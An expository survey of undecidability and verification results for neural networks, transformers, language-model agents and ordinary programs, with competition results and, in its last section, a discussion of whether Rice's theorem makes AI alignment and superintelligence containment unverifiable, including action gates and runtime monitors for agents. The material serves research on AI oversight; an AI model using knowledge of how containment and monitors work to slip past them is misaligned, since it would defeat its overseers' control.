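Codes that start with the digit 1 lie between ¼ and ½, and codes that start with 3 lie between ¾ and 1. A continuous function can rise from 1 to 3 in the gap between ½ and ¾, so the network can read the first digit of x with

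lead(x) = 1 + 8 ReLU(x − ½) − 8 ReLU(x − ¾).

It removes that digit by computing 4x − lead(x). For 7/16, lead(x) is 1 and the result is 28/16 − 1 = ¾, which is the code for the word 1. It puts a digit d in front of x by computing (x + d)/4.

These operations are enough to run a Turing machine. The network's first number holds the tape to the left of the head, starting with the nearest square. The second holds the machine's state, followed by the tape from the head onwards. When the head moves right, the network removes the first digit from the tape part of the second number and puts it at the front of the first number. The third number holds intermediate results.

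### A flag for invalid inputs

A reachability question covers a whole region of starting points, and almost none of them encode a tape. From a point that doesn't encode a tape, the network might reach the output region even if the machine never accepts anything. We can't fix this by first converting every starting point into a valid code, because valid codes have gaps between them everywhere. Any continuous function that outputs only valid codes is therefore constant on the region.

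Bournez and colleagues solved this by using the fourth number as a flag, which starts at 0. Before each simulated step, the network computes an error that is 0 if the leading digits of both tape codes are 1 or 3 and the state is valid, and positive otherwise. If the error is greater than the flag, the network raises the flag to match it, and it never lowers the flag. The output region includes only points where the flag is 0.

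For example, 1/3 is 0.111... in base 4, which encodes a tape with 0 on every square, so the flag stays at 0. The number 1/8 is 0.02 in base 4, and its first digit is invalid. The flag rises to ½ in the first repetition, so this starting point can never reach the output region.

An invalid digit further back triggers the flag only when it reaches the front. If it never does, it has no effect on the run, so we can replace it with a valid digit without changing the result.

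### How the number of repetitions affects the answer

This construction turns questions about Turing machines into questions about networks of width 4. Their difficulty depends on whether the number of repetitions has a limit T, and on whether we write T in unary or binary. The number 1,000 takes a thousand strokes in unary but only ten digits in binary.

| Limit on repetitions | Complexity of reachability | Reason |
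|---|---|---|
| T in unary | NP-complete | The question is at least T symbols long, so simulating T repetitions takes polynomial time |
| T in binary | NEXP-complete | A limit with n digits allows about 2^n repetitions |
| none | undecidable, complete for Sigma-1 | The halting problem reduces to it |

NEXP is the class of problems whose yes cases have certificates that an algorithm can check in exponential time. No NEXP-complete problem has a polynomial-time algorithm, and unlike the corresponding statement for NP, this is proved. Part of the difficulty is finding a suitable starting point. If the question specifies a single starting point, an algorithm can run the network from there, which takes at most exponential time.

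Bournez and colleagues prove undecidability by taking the input region to be a single point that encodes a Turing machine's blank tape. The network reaches the output region exactly when the machine halts. If the machine is universal, no algorithm can decide for every starting point whether even this one fixed network ever reaches the output region.

Reachability remains semi-decidable, because an algorithm can solve the problem with at most T repetitions for T = 1, 2, 3 and so on. Approximation doesn't make the problem decidable, because without a limit on repetitions, no algorithm can always estimate the network's lowest reachable output with an error of less than ¼.

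The construction depends on stretching the distance between nearby codes. Each time the network removes a digit, it multiplies that distance by 4, which brings digits from far back to the front. Some architectures prevent this by ensuring that the network never moves two points further apart. Bournez and colleagues believe that reachability with a limit on repetitions is easier for such networks, but they haven't proved it.

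### Smooth activations and a tolerance

Many networks use smooth activation functions, such as tanh, instead of ReLU. Deciding exact reachability for these networks involves equations with exponentials, and whether an algorithm can always solve these depends on unproved hypotheses. Bournez and colleagues therefore allow a tolerance δ. A checker must return yes if some input leads to within δ of the output region, and no if every output is more than 2δ away from it. Otherwise, either answer is acceptable.

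They proved that this version is NP-complete at width 6 for all common smooth activation functions, both for a single pass and for a limit written in unary. The proof uses the smooth network to imitate a ReLU network of width 4. Four units each pass on one number, and two more approximate a ReLU. A smooth unit can pass on a number almost unchanged because a small enough piece of a smooth curve is nearly straight. For instance, tanh(0.01x)/0.01 is about 0.99997 when x = 1.

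The proof doesn't extend to limits written in binary, because the errors could grow so much over exponentially many repetitions that the network would need doubly exponential precision. Whether the problem is NEXP-hard in that case is open.

### Rice's theorem for recurrent networks

A recurrent network keeps an internal state and updates it with each new input. Dantsin and Wolpert proved a version of Rice's theorem for such networks. One of their examples is robustness, which they define as continuity, meaning that a small enough change to the input changes the output as little as we like.

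The theorem is about an abstract model called an RNN machine. It has an infinite row of registers, each holding a natural number of any size, and a program that can set a register to zero, add 1 to it, subtract 1 from it, jump to another instruction or halt. Three more instructions add vectors, multiply a vector by a matrix and apply ReLU.

Without those three, the model is still a full register machine, which can compute anything a Turing machine can. To show that RNN machines are equally powerful, Dantsin and Wolpert translate each register program into an RNN machine that runs the same register instructions. This translation doesn't use the vector instructions, so the result would hold without them. The theorem therefore doesn't show that the recurrent networks people train have undecidable properties.

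The width-4 construction gives a version of Rice's theorem that does depend on the network. Here a program is a ReLU network together with an output region that marks the end of a run, and its behaviour is the function from the starting tape to the final tape. Turing machines can simulate these networks using exact fractions, and the networks can simulate Turing machines, so the networks form an acceptable programming system and Rice's theorem applies to them. But the result requires numbers with unlimited digits, which no actual network has.

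### What fixed precision changes

Computers usually store each number in a network using a fixed number of bits, such as 16 or 32. Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin (2025), in *Transformers are Inherently Succinct*, point out that a recurrent network whose state consists of D numbers with k bits each is a finite automaton with 2^(kD) states. Reachability is then decidable, with the same computational complexity as for finite machines in general. The width-4 network with 64-bit numbers has at most 2^256 states.

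Rounding also destroys the simulation quickly, because removing a digit multiplies any error by 4. A rounding error of 2^−53, typical of 64-bit arithmetic, grows to ½ after the network removes 26 digits in a row, and the next digit it reads is then meaningless.

For a single pass, fixed precision makes less difference. Alsmann and colleagues proved that reachability is still NP-complete when linear inequalities define the regions. The input can now serve as the certificate because it has a limited number of bits. The hardness proof also carries over because it needs only simple weights such as 0, ½ and 1, which computers can store exactly.

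*Scalable Verification of Quantized Neural Networks*, a 2020 technical report, suggested that fixed precision makes verification harder. It proved that the problem is PSPACE-hard if the specification can refer to individual bits. Alsmann and colleagues later showed that such specifications alone don't cause the increase in difficulty. The problem remains NP-complete if the network is given with its weights already rounded. It becomes PSPACE-hard when the number of bits is given separately, because a bit count written in a few binary digits can require exponentially long numbers.

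A proof that assumes exact arithmetic may not hold when the network runs on a computer that rounds numbers. Alsmann and colleagues cite Jia and Rinard, who showed in 2021 that rounding can invalidate the guarantees of verifiers that assume real numbers.

### Transformers

Large language models are transformers, which process sequences of tokens (words or pieces of words). In each layer, every position gives scores to other positions and uses them to gather information, a mechanism called attention. Softmax attention, the usual kind, takes a weighted average over all positions. Unique hard attention is a simplified kind that copies from the single position with the highest score.

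The basic verification question is whether a transformer accepts at least one sequence. If "accepts" means that it gives a forbidden output, then a transformer that accepts no sequence never gives that output. Sequences can be any length, so we can't test them all.

Bergsträßer and colleagues proved that this question is decidable but EXPSPACE-complete for transformers with unique hard attention. EXPSPACE is the class of problems an algorithm can solve with exponential memory, and its complete problems provably need more than polynomial memory. Deciding whether two such transformers accept the same sequences is equally hard.

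The proof uses transformers that check the record of a very long computation. The record is a sequence of rows, each with 2^n cells, and each cell carries an n-bit address. Attention can find the most recent cell with the same address, which is the one directly above in the previous row. The transformer can then check that every row follows from the one before. Its size grows only polynomially with n, although the computation uses 2^n cells of memory.

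With n = 8, each row has 256 cells. If the computation counts through all 256-bit numbers, its record has at least 2^256 rows. The transformer accepts this record and nothing shorter, so no feasible amount of testing would find an input that it accepts.

Bergsträßer and colleagues show that exponential memory is enough by translating the transformer into a formula of linear temporal logic, which may be exponentially longer. An algorithm can then determine whether some sequence satisfies the formula, using memory polynomial in the formula's length. If every layer instead attends to earlier positions and breaks ties in favour of the first match, the question is in NEXP.

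With other kinds of attention, whether the question is decidable can depend on numerical precision. Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange proved in *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability* (2024) that it is undecidable for the idealised transformers that theorists commonly study, but decidable with fixed-width arithmetic. According to *Checking Leakage Witnesses versus Certifying Bounded Non-Leakage* (2026), Sälzer and colleagues have since proved undecidability for softmax transformers with only two layers and no information about token order. The one-layer case is open.

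| Transformer | Does it accept any sequence? |
|---|---|
| Unique hard attention | decidable, EXPSPACE-complete |
| Two softmax layers, unlimited precision, no token order | undecidable |
| Fixed-width arithmetic | decidable, NEXP-hard in some cases |
| Two softmax layers, finite arithmetic, maximum length in unary | NP-complete |

The last row follows from a theorem in *Checking Leakage Witnesses* that deciding whether a transformer avoids a given output on every allowed sequence is coNP-complete. Sometimes the arithmetic imposes a maximum sequence length. *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought* (2026) gives a construction in which r bits record each token's position, so the transformer can handle at most 2^r tokens, or 65,536 with 16 bits.

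### Language models as general computers

*Memory Augmented Large Language Models are Computationally Universal* (Schuurmans, 2023) shows that a deterministic language model with a limited context is equivalent to a finite automaton. Schuurmans then connected Google's Flan-U-PaLM 540B to an external memory that it could read and write. With suitable prompts and no change to its weights, the model exactly simulated a universal Turing machine.

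That machine has only 15 states and two symbols, so a table of 30 rules describes it completely. Anything that reliably applies those rules could replace the model. The system is universal mainly because of the loop and the unlimited memory, so its universality is little evidence of the model's abilities.

*Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal* (2024) also objects that ordinary software outside the model did part of the computation by parsing the model's output. The paper removes both the parser and the external memory. The model appends new tokens to the end of a growing text while its context window moves forward from the beginning, so the text between the window and the end serves as memory. A universal machine in this form needs 2,027 rules, and with a single system prompt, Google's gemini-1.5-pro-001 applied all of them correctly.

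In ordinary use, a model's context holds only the most recent text, and earlier text is lost. A model with a limited context is therefore not universal, even with unlimited reasoning steps. If the context can grow without limit, whether a model is universal depends on its numerical precision. *Softmax Transformers are Turing-Complete* (2025) proves universality for transformers that multiply their attention scores by the logarithm of the text's length and don't round the scores to a fixed precision.

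*On the Turing Completeness of Transformers and Agents* (Qiao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) proves the opposite for a single transformer with fixed precision, even if it can write out its reasoning. Such a transformer gets the sum 1 + 1 + ... + 1 wrong for some numbers of terms. On long inputs, the numbers that mark each token's position start to repeat, and small attention weights round to zero. Many earlier universality proofs avoid this problem by building a different transformer for each maximum input length.

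Qiao and colleagues also found a limitation that remains even with unlimited precision. In the standard architecture with L layers, changing one of n tokens before the last changes the output scores by at most a constant times (ln n)^(L−1)/n. For two layers, (ln n)/n is about 0.007 for a thousand tokens and 0.000014 for a million. One token can change the right answer, so on long inputs the transformer can't always score the right answer higher than the others by a fixed margin.

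An agent can avoid these limits by working in small steps. Qiao and colleagues define an agent as a loop with a memory, two fixed-precision transformers and some simple tools. In each round, one transformer decides whether to stop, the other works out the next step, and a tool writes the result to memory. They prove that for every Turing machine, some agent of this kind simulates it on inputs of any length. *Neural Paging* (2026) gives a similar theorem and explicitly states the main condition, which is that the external memory must grow with the input.

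They also tested actual models on 1,300 arithmetic expressions with 1 to 30 operators. GLM4.5-air answered 72.9% correctly in a single response and 83.4% as an agent that carried out one operation at a time. With 30 operators, the agent's accuracy was 35 percentage points higher. On short expressions, the agent sometimes did no better than the single response, and sometimes did worse, because every extra step is another chance to make a mistake. The universality theorem requires every step to be right, but an agent that gets each step right 99% of the time completes 100 steps without a mistake only about 37% of the time.

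A language-model agent is therefore a general computer if it can continue for any number of rounds, its memory can grow without limit, and it applies its rules without error. The program is then part of the memory's initial contents, such as the user's instructions, and Rice's theorem applies to these programs even though the model's weights are fixed. No algorithm can decide, for all possible instructions, whether such an agent will ever send a given message. The question is decidable for a deterministic agent with a fixed limit on rounds, as it is for any program with a time limit.

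## How checkers perform in experiments and in use

The proofs so far show that every checker fails on some program, but not how common such programs are. Pérez-Acle measured this for random programs, and yearly competitions measure it for programs and neural networks that researchers have collected.

### Short tests on random programs

Pérez-Acle generated 2.2 million random programs, 200,000 at each even length from 4 to 24 instructions. Each instruction could set, copy or change a register, jump, publish a value, perform the forbidden act, or return. Each safety test ran a program for a fixed number of steps and approved it unless it performed the forbidden act within those steps.

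Pérez-Acle checked the tests' answers against labels from another source. A program got a label only if it halted, returned to an earlier configuration, entered a cycle that a sound method could recognise, or had code that settled the question, for example by not containing the forbidden instruction. Pérez-Acle counted all other programs as unresolved and excluded them from the error rates.

About 1.6% of the programs were unsafe, or roughly 35,000.

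| Length of the test | Largest share of unsafe programs missed at any program length |
|---|---|
| 8 steps | 30.2% |
| 16 steps | 2.9% |
| 32 steps | 0.2% |
| 64 steps | two programs in the whole sample |
| 128 steps or more | none |

The 8-step test missed no unsafe programs of 4 instructions, but the share it missed rose steadily with program length, reaching 30.2% at 24 instructions. Because few programs are unsafe, it wrongly approved only about one in 200 of all programs of that length. At every length, at least half of the unsafe programs performed the act within six steps. The slowest in the sample took 123, so a 128-step test would have caught them all. By the 3/n rule for zero failures in n trials, we can be 95% confident that such a test would miss fewer than about one in 12,000 unsafe programs drawn and labelled in the same way.

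Longer tests did not remove the errors on the confidentiality rule. The test ran each program once with each secret and compared what the two runs had published. With 128 steps or more, it approved no leaking program, but it refused 5,433 compliant programs at 1,024 steps and 5,434 at 4,096. Among the longest programs, this was 0.37% of the compliant ones. Every program wrongly refused at these two limits publishes the same endless sequence for both secrets, but at different speeds. If the test compared only as many values as the slower run had published, it would approve these programs, but it would also approve a leaking program that publishes a 0 for one secret and nothing for the other.

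### What a random sample leaves out

Pérez-Acle warns that sampling programs differently would give different rates. Programmers often write deliberate delays, such as sending a reminder after 30 days, but random sequences of instructions rarely contain anything similar. The sample also includes only programs of up to 24 instructions, and a given test misses a larger share of violations in longer programs. Finally, the error rates exclude the unresolved programs, for which undecidability matters most.

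Random sampling is unlikely to produce the Goldbach program. Pérez-Acle ran it for a million steps, which covered every even number up to 2,000,004, and it never performed the act. A similar program searched for a square of at least one million and performed the act at step 1,001. A test can therefore expose a false conjecture if the counterexample comes early enough.

Programs written to defeat a checker give the opposite result from random ones. For each of eight checkers, Pérez-Acle built the self-referential program from the proof about time limits, with limits ranging from 8 to 1,024 steps. The checker that ran its program for the full limit was right every time, and the other seven were wrong every time. One of the seven stopped running its program at half the limit, and the program performed the act three steps later. Others searched the program's text for the forbidden instruction,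 judged it by its length or flipped a coin.

Such programs are also short. Pérez-Acle took four sound checkers of 64 to 409 characters and wrote out the safe program that each one misses. Each program was about 940 characters longer than its checker. Testing a checker on random programs may therefore never reveal a failure that an adversary can produce at will.

### Verifiers for neural networks

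In a yearly competition, verifiers answer reachability questions about neural networks, such as whether a small change to an image can change its classification. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports how 13 verifiers performed on 3,373 questions about 467 networks. The time limit was typically between 20 seconds and 20 minutes per question. A right answer earned 10 points and a wrong one lost 150, so returning "unknown" gave a better expected score unless the answer was at least 94% likely to be right.

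| Verifier | Properties proved | Counterexamples found | Share solved | Wrong or unsupported answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 1,982 | 1,182 | 93.8% | 1 |
| Vibecheck | 1,947 | 1,161 | 92.1% | 0 |
| PyRAT | 1,586 | 1,093 | 79.4% | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 1,639 | 998 | 78.2% | 94 |
| SuperSimple | 544 | 1,007 | 46.0% | 14 |

Reachability for ReLU networks is NP-complete, so these verifiers avoid trying every activation pattern. Most of them compute bounds on each unit's value, which is a form of abstract interpretation. For the earlier network ReLU(x − ½) + ReLU(½ − x), the question is again whether any x from 0 to 1 gives an output of at least 0.6. Each ReLU's input lies between −½ and ½, so each ReLU gives at most ½, and the network's output is at most 1. This bound is correct but too loose to answer the question, because it doesn't account for the two units never being active together.

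The verifier can now split the range of x at ½. For x from 0 to ½, the first unit gives 0 and the second at most ½, so the output is at most ½. For x from ½ to 1, the units swap roles and the same bound holds. These two easy calculations settle the question without finding the network's exact behaviour. In the worst case, however, the number of splits grows exponentially and the verifier runs out of time.

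Konstantin Kaulen wrote SuperSimple as a baseline that searches for counterexamples and then computes bounds without splitting, so its results give some idea of how much splitting contributes. It found 85% as many counterexamples as α,β-CROWN but only 27% as many proofs, though it also ran without a graphics processor. For these networks too, it is easier to find a violation than to prove that there is none.

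For one set of questions, Edoardo Manino of the University of Manchester used the encoding from the hardness proof to turn 100 random logical formulas, with up to 100 variables each, into ReLU networks. Four verifiers answered all 100 correctly. NP-completeness limits what a verifier can do on every network as networks grow, but formulas of this size are evidently still manageable.

Other sets were much harder. For three traffic-sign networks whose weights are almost all +1 or −1, α,β-CROWN found counterexamples to 36 of 45 properties, and no verifier proved any of the rest. In another set, the best verifier solved 38 of 60 questions. Kaulen had selected these after running α,β-CROWN on 60,000 robustness questions for up to 1,000 seconds each. Only 5% of the 60,000 timed out, but 36 of the 60 had timed out or taken more than 100 seconds. The α,β-CROWN team had also removed easy questions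 from several other sets, so the shares solved can't be used to estimate how often a verifier would succeed on an ordinary network.

The competition probably undercounts wrong answers, because it accepts a claimed proof unless another verifier produces a valid counterexample. On 200 questions about image transformers, the verifier ACT reported 200 proofs and α,β-CROWN only 123. Nobody found a counterexample, so ACT received full points, though seven of its answers in another set were wrong. To catch such errors, the α,β-CROWN team contributed a set of 60 questions, some with hidden counterexamples that are hard to find with the usual search methods. On this set, NeuralSAT gave eight wrong answers and α,β-CROWN gave its only one.

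Rounding also affects what counts as a counterexample. Until 2026, the organisers accepted inputs that broke a property only within a small tolerance, so in principle two verifiers could give opposite answers and both be right. Since then, a counterexample refutes another verifier's proof only if it breaks the property with no tolerance when the organisers run the network on a fixed version of the software.

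The largest network, the image classifier VGGNet-16, has 138 million parameters. α,β-CROWN proved all 18 properties in that network's set, some of which allow every pixel to vary slightly. Flan-U-PaLM, the language model that Schuurmans used to simulate a universal Turing machine, has 540 billion parameters, about 3,900 times as many. The gap is wider for networks whose architecture is closer to that of a language model. The two image transformers on which ACT and α,β-CROWN disagreed have two or three layers and at most 76,000 parameters.

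The questions are also narrower than the ones people ask about deployed models. One set concerns networks that recognise when a user asks whether a chatbot is human or asks for medical advice. The proof covers only a classifier with about 4,000 parameters, which receives each sentence as a list of 30 numbers, and not the much larger language model that produces the list.

### Verifiers for ordinary programs

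*Evaluating Software Verifiers for C, Java, and SV-LIB (Report on SV-COMP 2026)*, by Beyer and Strejček (2026), describes the largest comparison of tools that automatically check C programs. The comparison had 36,402 C tasks, each consisting of a program and a property. Verifiers had 15 minutes of processor time and 15 gigabytes of memory per task.

| Category | Tasks | Winner | Solved | False alarms | Wrong proofs |
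|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never reaches an error | 14,375 | CPAchecker | 56% | 2 | 0 |
| Uses memory safely | 4,145 | Symbiotic | 92% | 0 | 2 |
| Several threads | 3,124 | Deagle | 80% | 1 | 3 |
| No integer overflow | 8,218 | UParalizer | 82% | 0 | 0 |
| Always halts | 2,146 | PROTON | 83% | 1 | 0 |
| Real software | 4,394 | Mopsa | 44% | 0 | 0 |

"Always halts" is a Pi-2 question and "never reaches an error" is Pi-1, which is lower in the arithmetical hierarchy, yet the winner solved a much larger share of the halting tasks. A question's place in the hierarchy depends on its hardest cases, and a benchmark may contain few of those. The two categories also use different programs, so the comparison doesn't show that halting is easier to check in general.

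The runners-up on halting, UAutomizer and AProVE, solved 73% and 47% of the tasks and made no mistakes. These tools look for a quantity that falls with every round of a loop and can't fall forever, or for a state from which the program provably never leaves a loop. If they find neither in time, they give no answer, so they don't solve the halting problem.

Across all C categories, CPAchecker solved 21,632 tasks, or 59%, with four false alarms and no wrong proofs. UAutomizer came first in the ranking, which gives small categories more weight. It solved 16,550 tasks and made ten mistakes, or about one in 1,700 answers. Verifiers are therefore seldom wrong on such tasks, but they leave a large share unsolved.

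In many categories, a verifier must also supply a certificate that an independent tool can confirm. If the program has a fault, the certificate describes a run that leads to it, and if the program is correct, the certificate outlines a proof. Confirming an answer should be easier than finding it, so in 2026 the organisers cut the time for checking a correctness certificate from 15 minutes to five. UAutomizer earned no points for 736 right answers because no tool confirmed the required certificates. Certificate formats are still incomplete or missing for many properties of programs with threads or complex data.

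A verifier that only proves properties can be fast and useful. Goblint, which uses abstract interpretation, earned its whole score from proofs. It completed 10,364 proofs in 24 hours of processor time, and none were wrong. UAutomizer completed 11,686 in 200 hours, and three were wrong.

The opposite policy is to give a definite answer almost every time. In the results that SV-COMP (2026) published online, the analyser Infer scored −104,028 points on a set of 6,789 programs, all of them correct. Each false alarm loses 16 points, so Infer must have raised at least 6,502. No team had prepared Infer for this year's competition, and a programmer who uses it to look for bugs has different needs. But the score illustrates why a checker that has to answer undecidable questions quickly needs the option to abstain.

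### A list between what must run and what may run

A checker in a competition can abstain, but a gatekeeper must eventually admit or reject each program. Pérez-Acle's Theorem 4 describes when a gatekeeper can still succeed. Let P be the set of programs that obey the rule, which the gatekeeper may admit, and let O be the smaller set within P that it must admit. The gatekeeper succeeds if the set A of programs it admits contains all of O and nothing outside P.

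By Theorem 4, a gatekeeper that always reaches a decision can succeed exactly when some decidable set A lies between O and P. If the gatekeeper may leave a program waiting forever, A only needs to be semi-decidable. This holds because the set of programs a successful gatekeeper admits is such an A, and conversely, an algorithm for A can serve as the gatekeeper.

The theorem is therefore close to a restatement of the definitions, and Hamlen and colleagues had already covered the case where O equals P. It is useful because it separates the two sets. If O equals P, the gatekeeper has to recognise every safe program, which no algorithm can do. But if O contains only the programs that load a number and return it, all of which are safe, the gatekeeper can recognise them from their two instructions.

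Making O smaller than P doesn't always help. Suppose the gatekeeper need only admit the safe programs of the form "run p on x, then perform the forbidden act". It may now reject infinitely many other safe programs, but no suitable A exists, because it would still have to confirm every case in which p runs forever on x. O has to consist of programs that some algorithm can recognize as safe, and designers of practical checkers choose O accordingly.

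### Checkers that make programmers adapt

Linux lets users load small programs into its core, the kernel, for example to filter network traffic. A fault there could crash the whole machine, so the eBPF verifier checks each program first and accepts it only if it can establish that the program stops and touches only permitted memory. It follows the possible paths through the program and records the range of values each register can hold, which is again abstract interpretation. It always reaches a decision because it rejects any program that would require it to examine more than a million instructions.

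The verifier rejects some safe programs. A program that reads byte i of a network packet normally has to compare i with the packet's length first. If i can never be too large, but for a reason the verifier doesn't track, the verifier still rejects the program, and the programmer has to add a comparison that always succeeds. The verifier accepts the new program, even though it behaves exactly like the old one. Pérez-Acle classifies this verifier as a decidable set A that leaves out some of P. It works because programmers can usually move a rejected program into A with little work.

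Type systems in most programming languages make the same trade-off. A type checker assigns each expression a type, such as "number" or "text", and rejects operations that don't fit. Consider a program that multiplies the word "cat" by 3 if 1 equals 2, and otherwise returns 0. It runs without error because it never attempts the multiplication. A typical checker still rejects it, because it checks both branches without working out which one the program takes. A checker could handle this condition as a special case, but if the condition were "p halts on x", no checker could decide it for every p and x.

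A type checker can also be very fast, since its rules follow the structure of the program's text. However, it establishes only what the types express. In most languages, a function with the type "takes a list of numbers and returns a list of numbers" may sort the list, reverse it or return an empty one. More expressive types can require the result to be sorted, but the programmer then has to supply part of the proof.

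### Limits and proofs that come with the program

Ethereum, a network that runs programs for its users and records the results, limits the programs' running time. Each instruction uses a certain amount of gas, the network's unit of computation, and the sender of a transaction sets a gas limit in advance. If the gas runs out, the computers on the network stop the program and undo its changes, but the sender still pays for the gas.

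In Pérez-Acle's terms, the gas limit replaces the original rule with a bounded one, which can be decided with about as much computation as running the program. But the limit covers only one transaction. A program on Ethereum keeps its data between transactions, so a question such as "can any sequence of transactions empty this account?" spans an unlimited number of runs. To answer it, developers need the same verifiers and proofs as for other software.

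With proof-carrying code, the supplier of a program attaches a proof that it obeys the rule, and the user's computer only checks the proof. The proof is a certificate of the kind used in Pérez-Acle's rulebooks, so the check always stops. The supplier has to find the proof, but usually knows why the program works. Like any sound rulebook, the rules of proof fail to certify infinitely many safe programs, but this matters little to a supplier who can prove that their program is safe.

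Some companies now screen programs with a trained model that predicts whether code is safe. The model always answers quickly, so by the results on time limits it must be wrong about some programs. It can accept unsafe programs as well as reject safe ones, whereas the eBPF verifier is designed to err only by rejecting safe ones. The model therefore can't guarantee that a program it accepts is safe, and its measured error rate applies only to programs similar to those it was tested on.

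### Programs that can only propose actions

A gatekeeper can also judge each action as it comes instead of judging the whole program, as execution monitors do. *Intent-Driven Computing* (McCann, 2026) builds this approach into a programming language. Programs can run any computation, but they can't send a message or change a file directly. They can only produce an "intent", a finite record that names an action, its target and its details. A separate component compares each intent with a policy, logs the decision, then carries out the action, refuses it or waits for a person to approve it.

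"This program never issues a refund above the limit" is a semantic property, and no algorithm can decide it for all programs. Checking a single refund against the limit involves only one number in one record. McCann requires every policy rule to be an algorithm that always stops, so the component always returns a result. Rice's theorem doesn't apply because the component never evaluates the program's behaviour as a whole.

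McCann's company, Mashin, has used the proof assistant Rocq to check 454 theorems about the design, including one that no action takes place without a logged decision to allow it. The theorems apply to a mathematical model of the language. The evidence that the software matches this model is more than 70,000 random tests, which found no disagreement between the two. A fault in the software or the system beneath it could still give a program another way to reach the outside world.

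The language has the same limits as gates in general, so it can't ensure that every customer eventually gets a reply. A logged and permitted action can still be unwise, because McCann's guarantee depends on the quality of the written policy.

### The cost of a complete proof

When none of these restrictions is acceptable, people can still prove that one particular program is correct. The best-known example is seL4, a small operating-system kernel that isolates programs from one another. In 2009, a team in Australia led by Gerwin Klein completed a proof that the kernel's C code does only what its specification allows, for every input.

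The kernel had about 8,700 lines of C, and its proof had about 200,000 lines, or 23 for each line of code. The team spent roughly two person-years designing and writing the kernel and about 20 on the proof. About nine of those 20 went into tools and libraries that later projects could reuse. The team also adapted the program to the checking method by avoiding features of C that make proofs harder, such as pointers to a function's local variables.

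The proof assistant Isabelle checked every step, but in 2009 the team assumed that the compiler translated the C code correctly, that some 600 lines of hand-written machine instructions and the start-up code were right, and that the hardware worked as its manual describes. Later work extended the proof to the compiled code on some processors. No proof about the code can remove the assumption about hardware, and a kernel that meets its specification can still lack something users need if the specification omits it.

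AI could reduce the largest part of this work, which is writing the proofs. A proof assistant applies the same rules to every proof, so a proof written by an AI is as good as one that took a team years. In number theory, for example, GPT-6 Astra wrote a Lean proof of the weaker Goldbach conjecture. Deciding what to prove still takes work, as Karazoupis's misworded version of Goldbach's conjecture illustrates. For a kernel, someone who understands its purpose must still read the specification and judge the assumptions.

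The 2026 neural network competition also provides evidence on how much work it takes to build a checker. A team at Stony Brook University built Vibecheck in two months with Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, mostly using the model Opus 4.8. Ladner and colleagues report that it came second with 2,279 of 2,400 possible points, ahead of tools that research groups had developed for years, and that none of its answers in the main track counted as wrong.

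However, Vibecheck itself has not been proved correct, and neither have most of its rivals. When Vibecheck reports that a property holds, users have to trust a large program that an AI wrote. Ladner and colleagues therefore set a long-term goal for every verifier to output a proof when it reports that a property holds. A much smaller program could then check the proof, so it would no longer matter who wrote the verifier.

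## Arguments from the theorem to AI alignment

An AI system is aligned if it does what people intend. Some researchers argue from Rice's theorem that nobody can verify alignment. They reason that an AI system is a program and alignment is a semantic property that some programs have and others lack, so no algorithm can decide which programs are aligned. This conclusion is correct for the set of all programs, under any nontrivial definition of alignment that depends only on behaviour. Researchers disagree about what it implies for the systems people actually build.

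### The argument that nobody can verify alignment

*Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) applies the argument to superintelligence, a hypothetical agent far more intelligent than any human. The paper models it as a program R that receives the state of the world, D, and acts on the result. Containing it would require a procedure that lets R run on D exactly when this harms no humans. The paper proves that no algorithm can decide, for every R and D, whether running R on D harms humans. The proof uses the construction that Pérez-Acle later used for the safety rule.

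To extend the result from all programs to a superintelligence, they assume that it can simulate a universal Turing machine and that its language includes an operation that harms humans. They see no use in restricting it to the kinds of program that existing verification methods can handle, because a machine that is to help with epidemics, poverty or climate change needs a general-purpose language and powerful sensors. They think the best we can hope for is a checker with a small but positive error rate. Brcic and Yampolskiy (2021), in *Impossibility Results in AI*, similarly conclude that such results rule out 100% guarantees of security.

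Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, extends the argument to finite computers, to systems that rewrite themselves and to AI systems that supervise one another, but accepts that an algorithm can check any single finite system. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, adds that people disagree about what AI should be aligned with, and that aligned systems can cause harm together. Großmann accepts, however, that the complexity results describe worst cases and that narrow alignment problems may be solvable.

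### Two replies

Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, accept that no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary AI system is aligned. They propose that developers start from a finite set of models and operations that they have proved to be aligned, and build systems only by combining these. This gives an infinite list of systems, each aligned by construction. A later version of the paper appeared in *Scientific Reports* in 2025.

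Melo and colleagues also want every system to halt, so that there is always an output to judge. A judge function then accepts or rejects the output based on both the input and the output, and the system replaces any rejected output with a default one that the judge accepts. They acknowledge that halting alone doesn't make a system aligned.

The other reply is that the theorem is irrelevant. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge, points out that developers study particular programs. Pythagoras's theorem has a proof even though no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement. Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro argued in 2023 that developers should run only systems they can prove safe. In 2024 David Dalrymple and colleagues set out a programme called guaranteed safe AI, which, as Großmann describes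 it, combines a model of the world, a safety specification and a verifier. On this view, a developer who can't prove a system safe discards it and tries another.

### From all programs to one system

A trained model with fixed weights is a single program, so the question "is it aligned?" has a single answer, and the term "undecidable" doesn't apply. This is why Alfonseca and colleagues need their assumption about universal machines. A program that can run any other program gives infinitely many cases, one for each input.

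But the proof depends on which programs a superintelligence actually runs, and the assumption covers only those it can run. Suppose a system simulates any program it receives, in a language that includes a harmful operation, but never performs that operation itself. This system meets the assumption, yet the operation harms no one on any input. CSER makes a similar point about people, who could work through any program by hand with pencil and paper but have reasons for the ones they choose.

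The argument does hold for a system that carries out every program it receives, including any harmful steps. No algorithm can decide for every input whether such a system will do harm. CSER answers that developers can design AI that doesn't run arbitrary subroutines. However, coding agents routinely run programs that they or their users have written, so this design would give up an ability people want. Developers can instead add a gate that each of the agent's actions must pass before it is carried out.

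Großmann cites the containment result as showing that no one can decide at runtime whether an action will cause harm. The proof doesn't show this, because a monitor could recognise and block the harmful operation when the program reaches it. Real actions can be hard to judge for other reasons, for example because the harm only appears months later.

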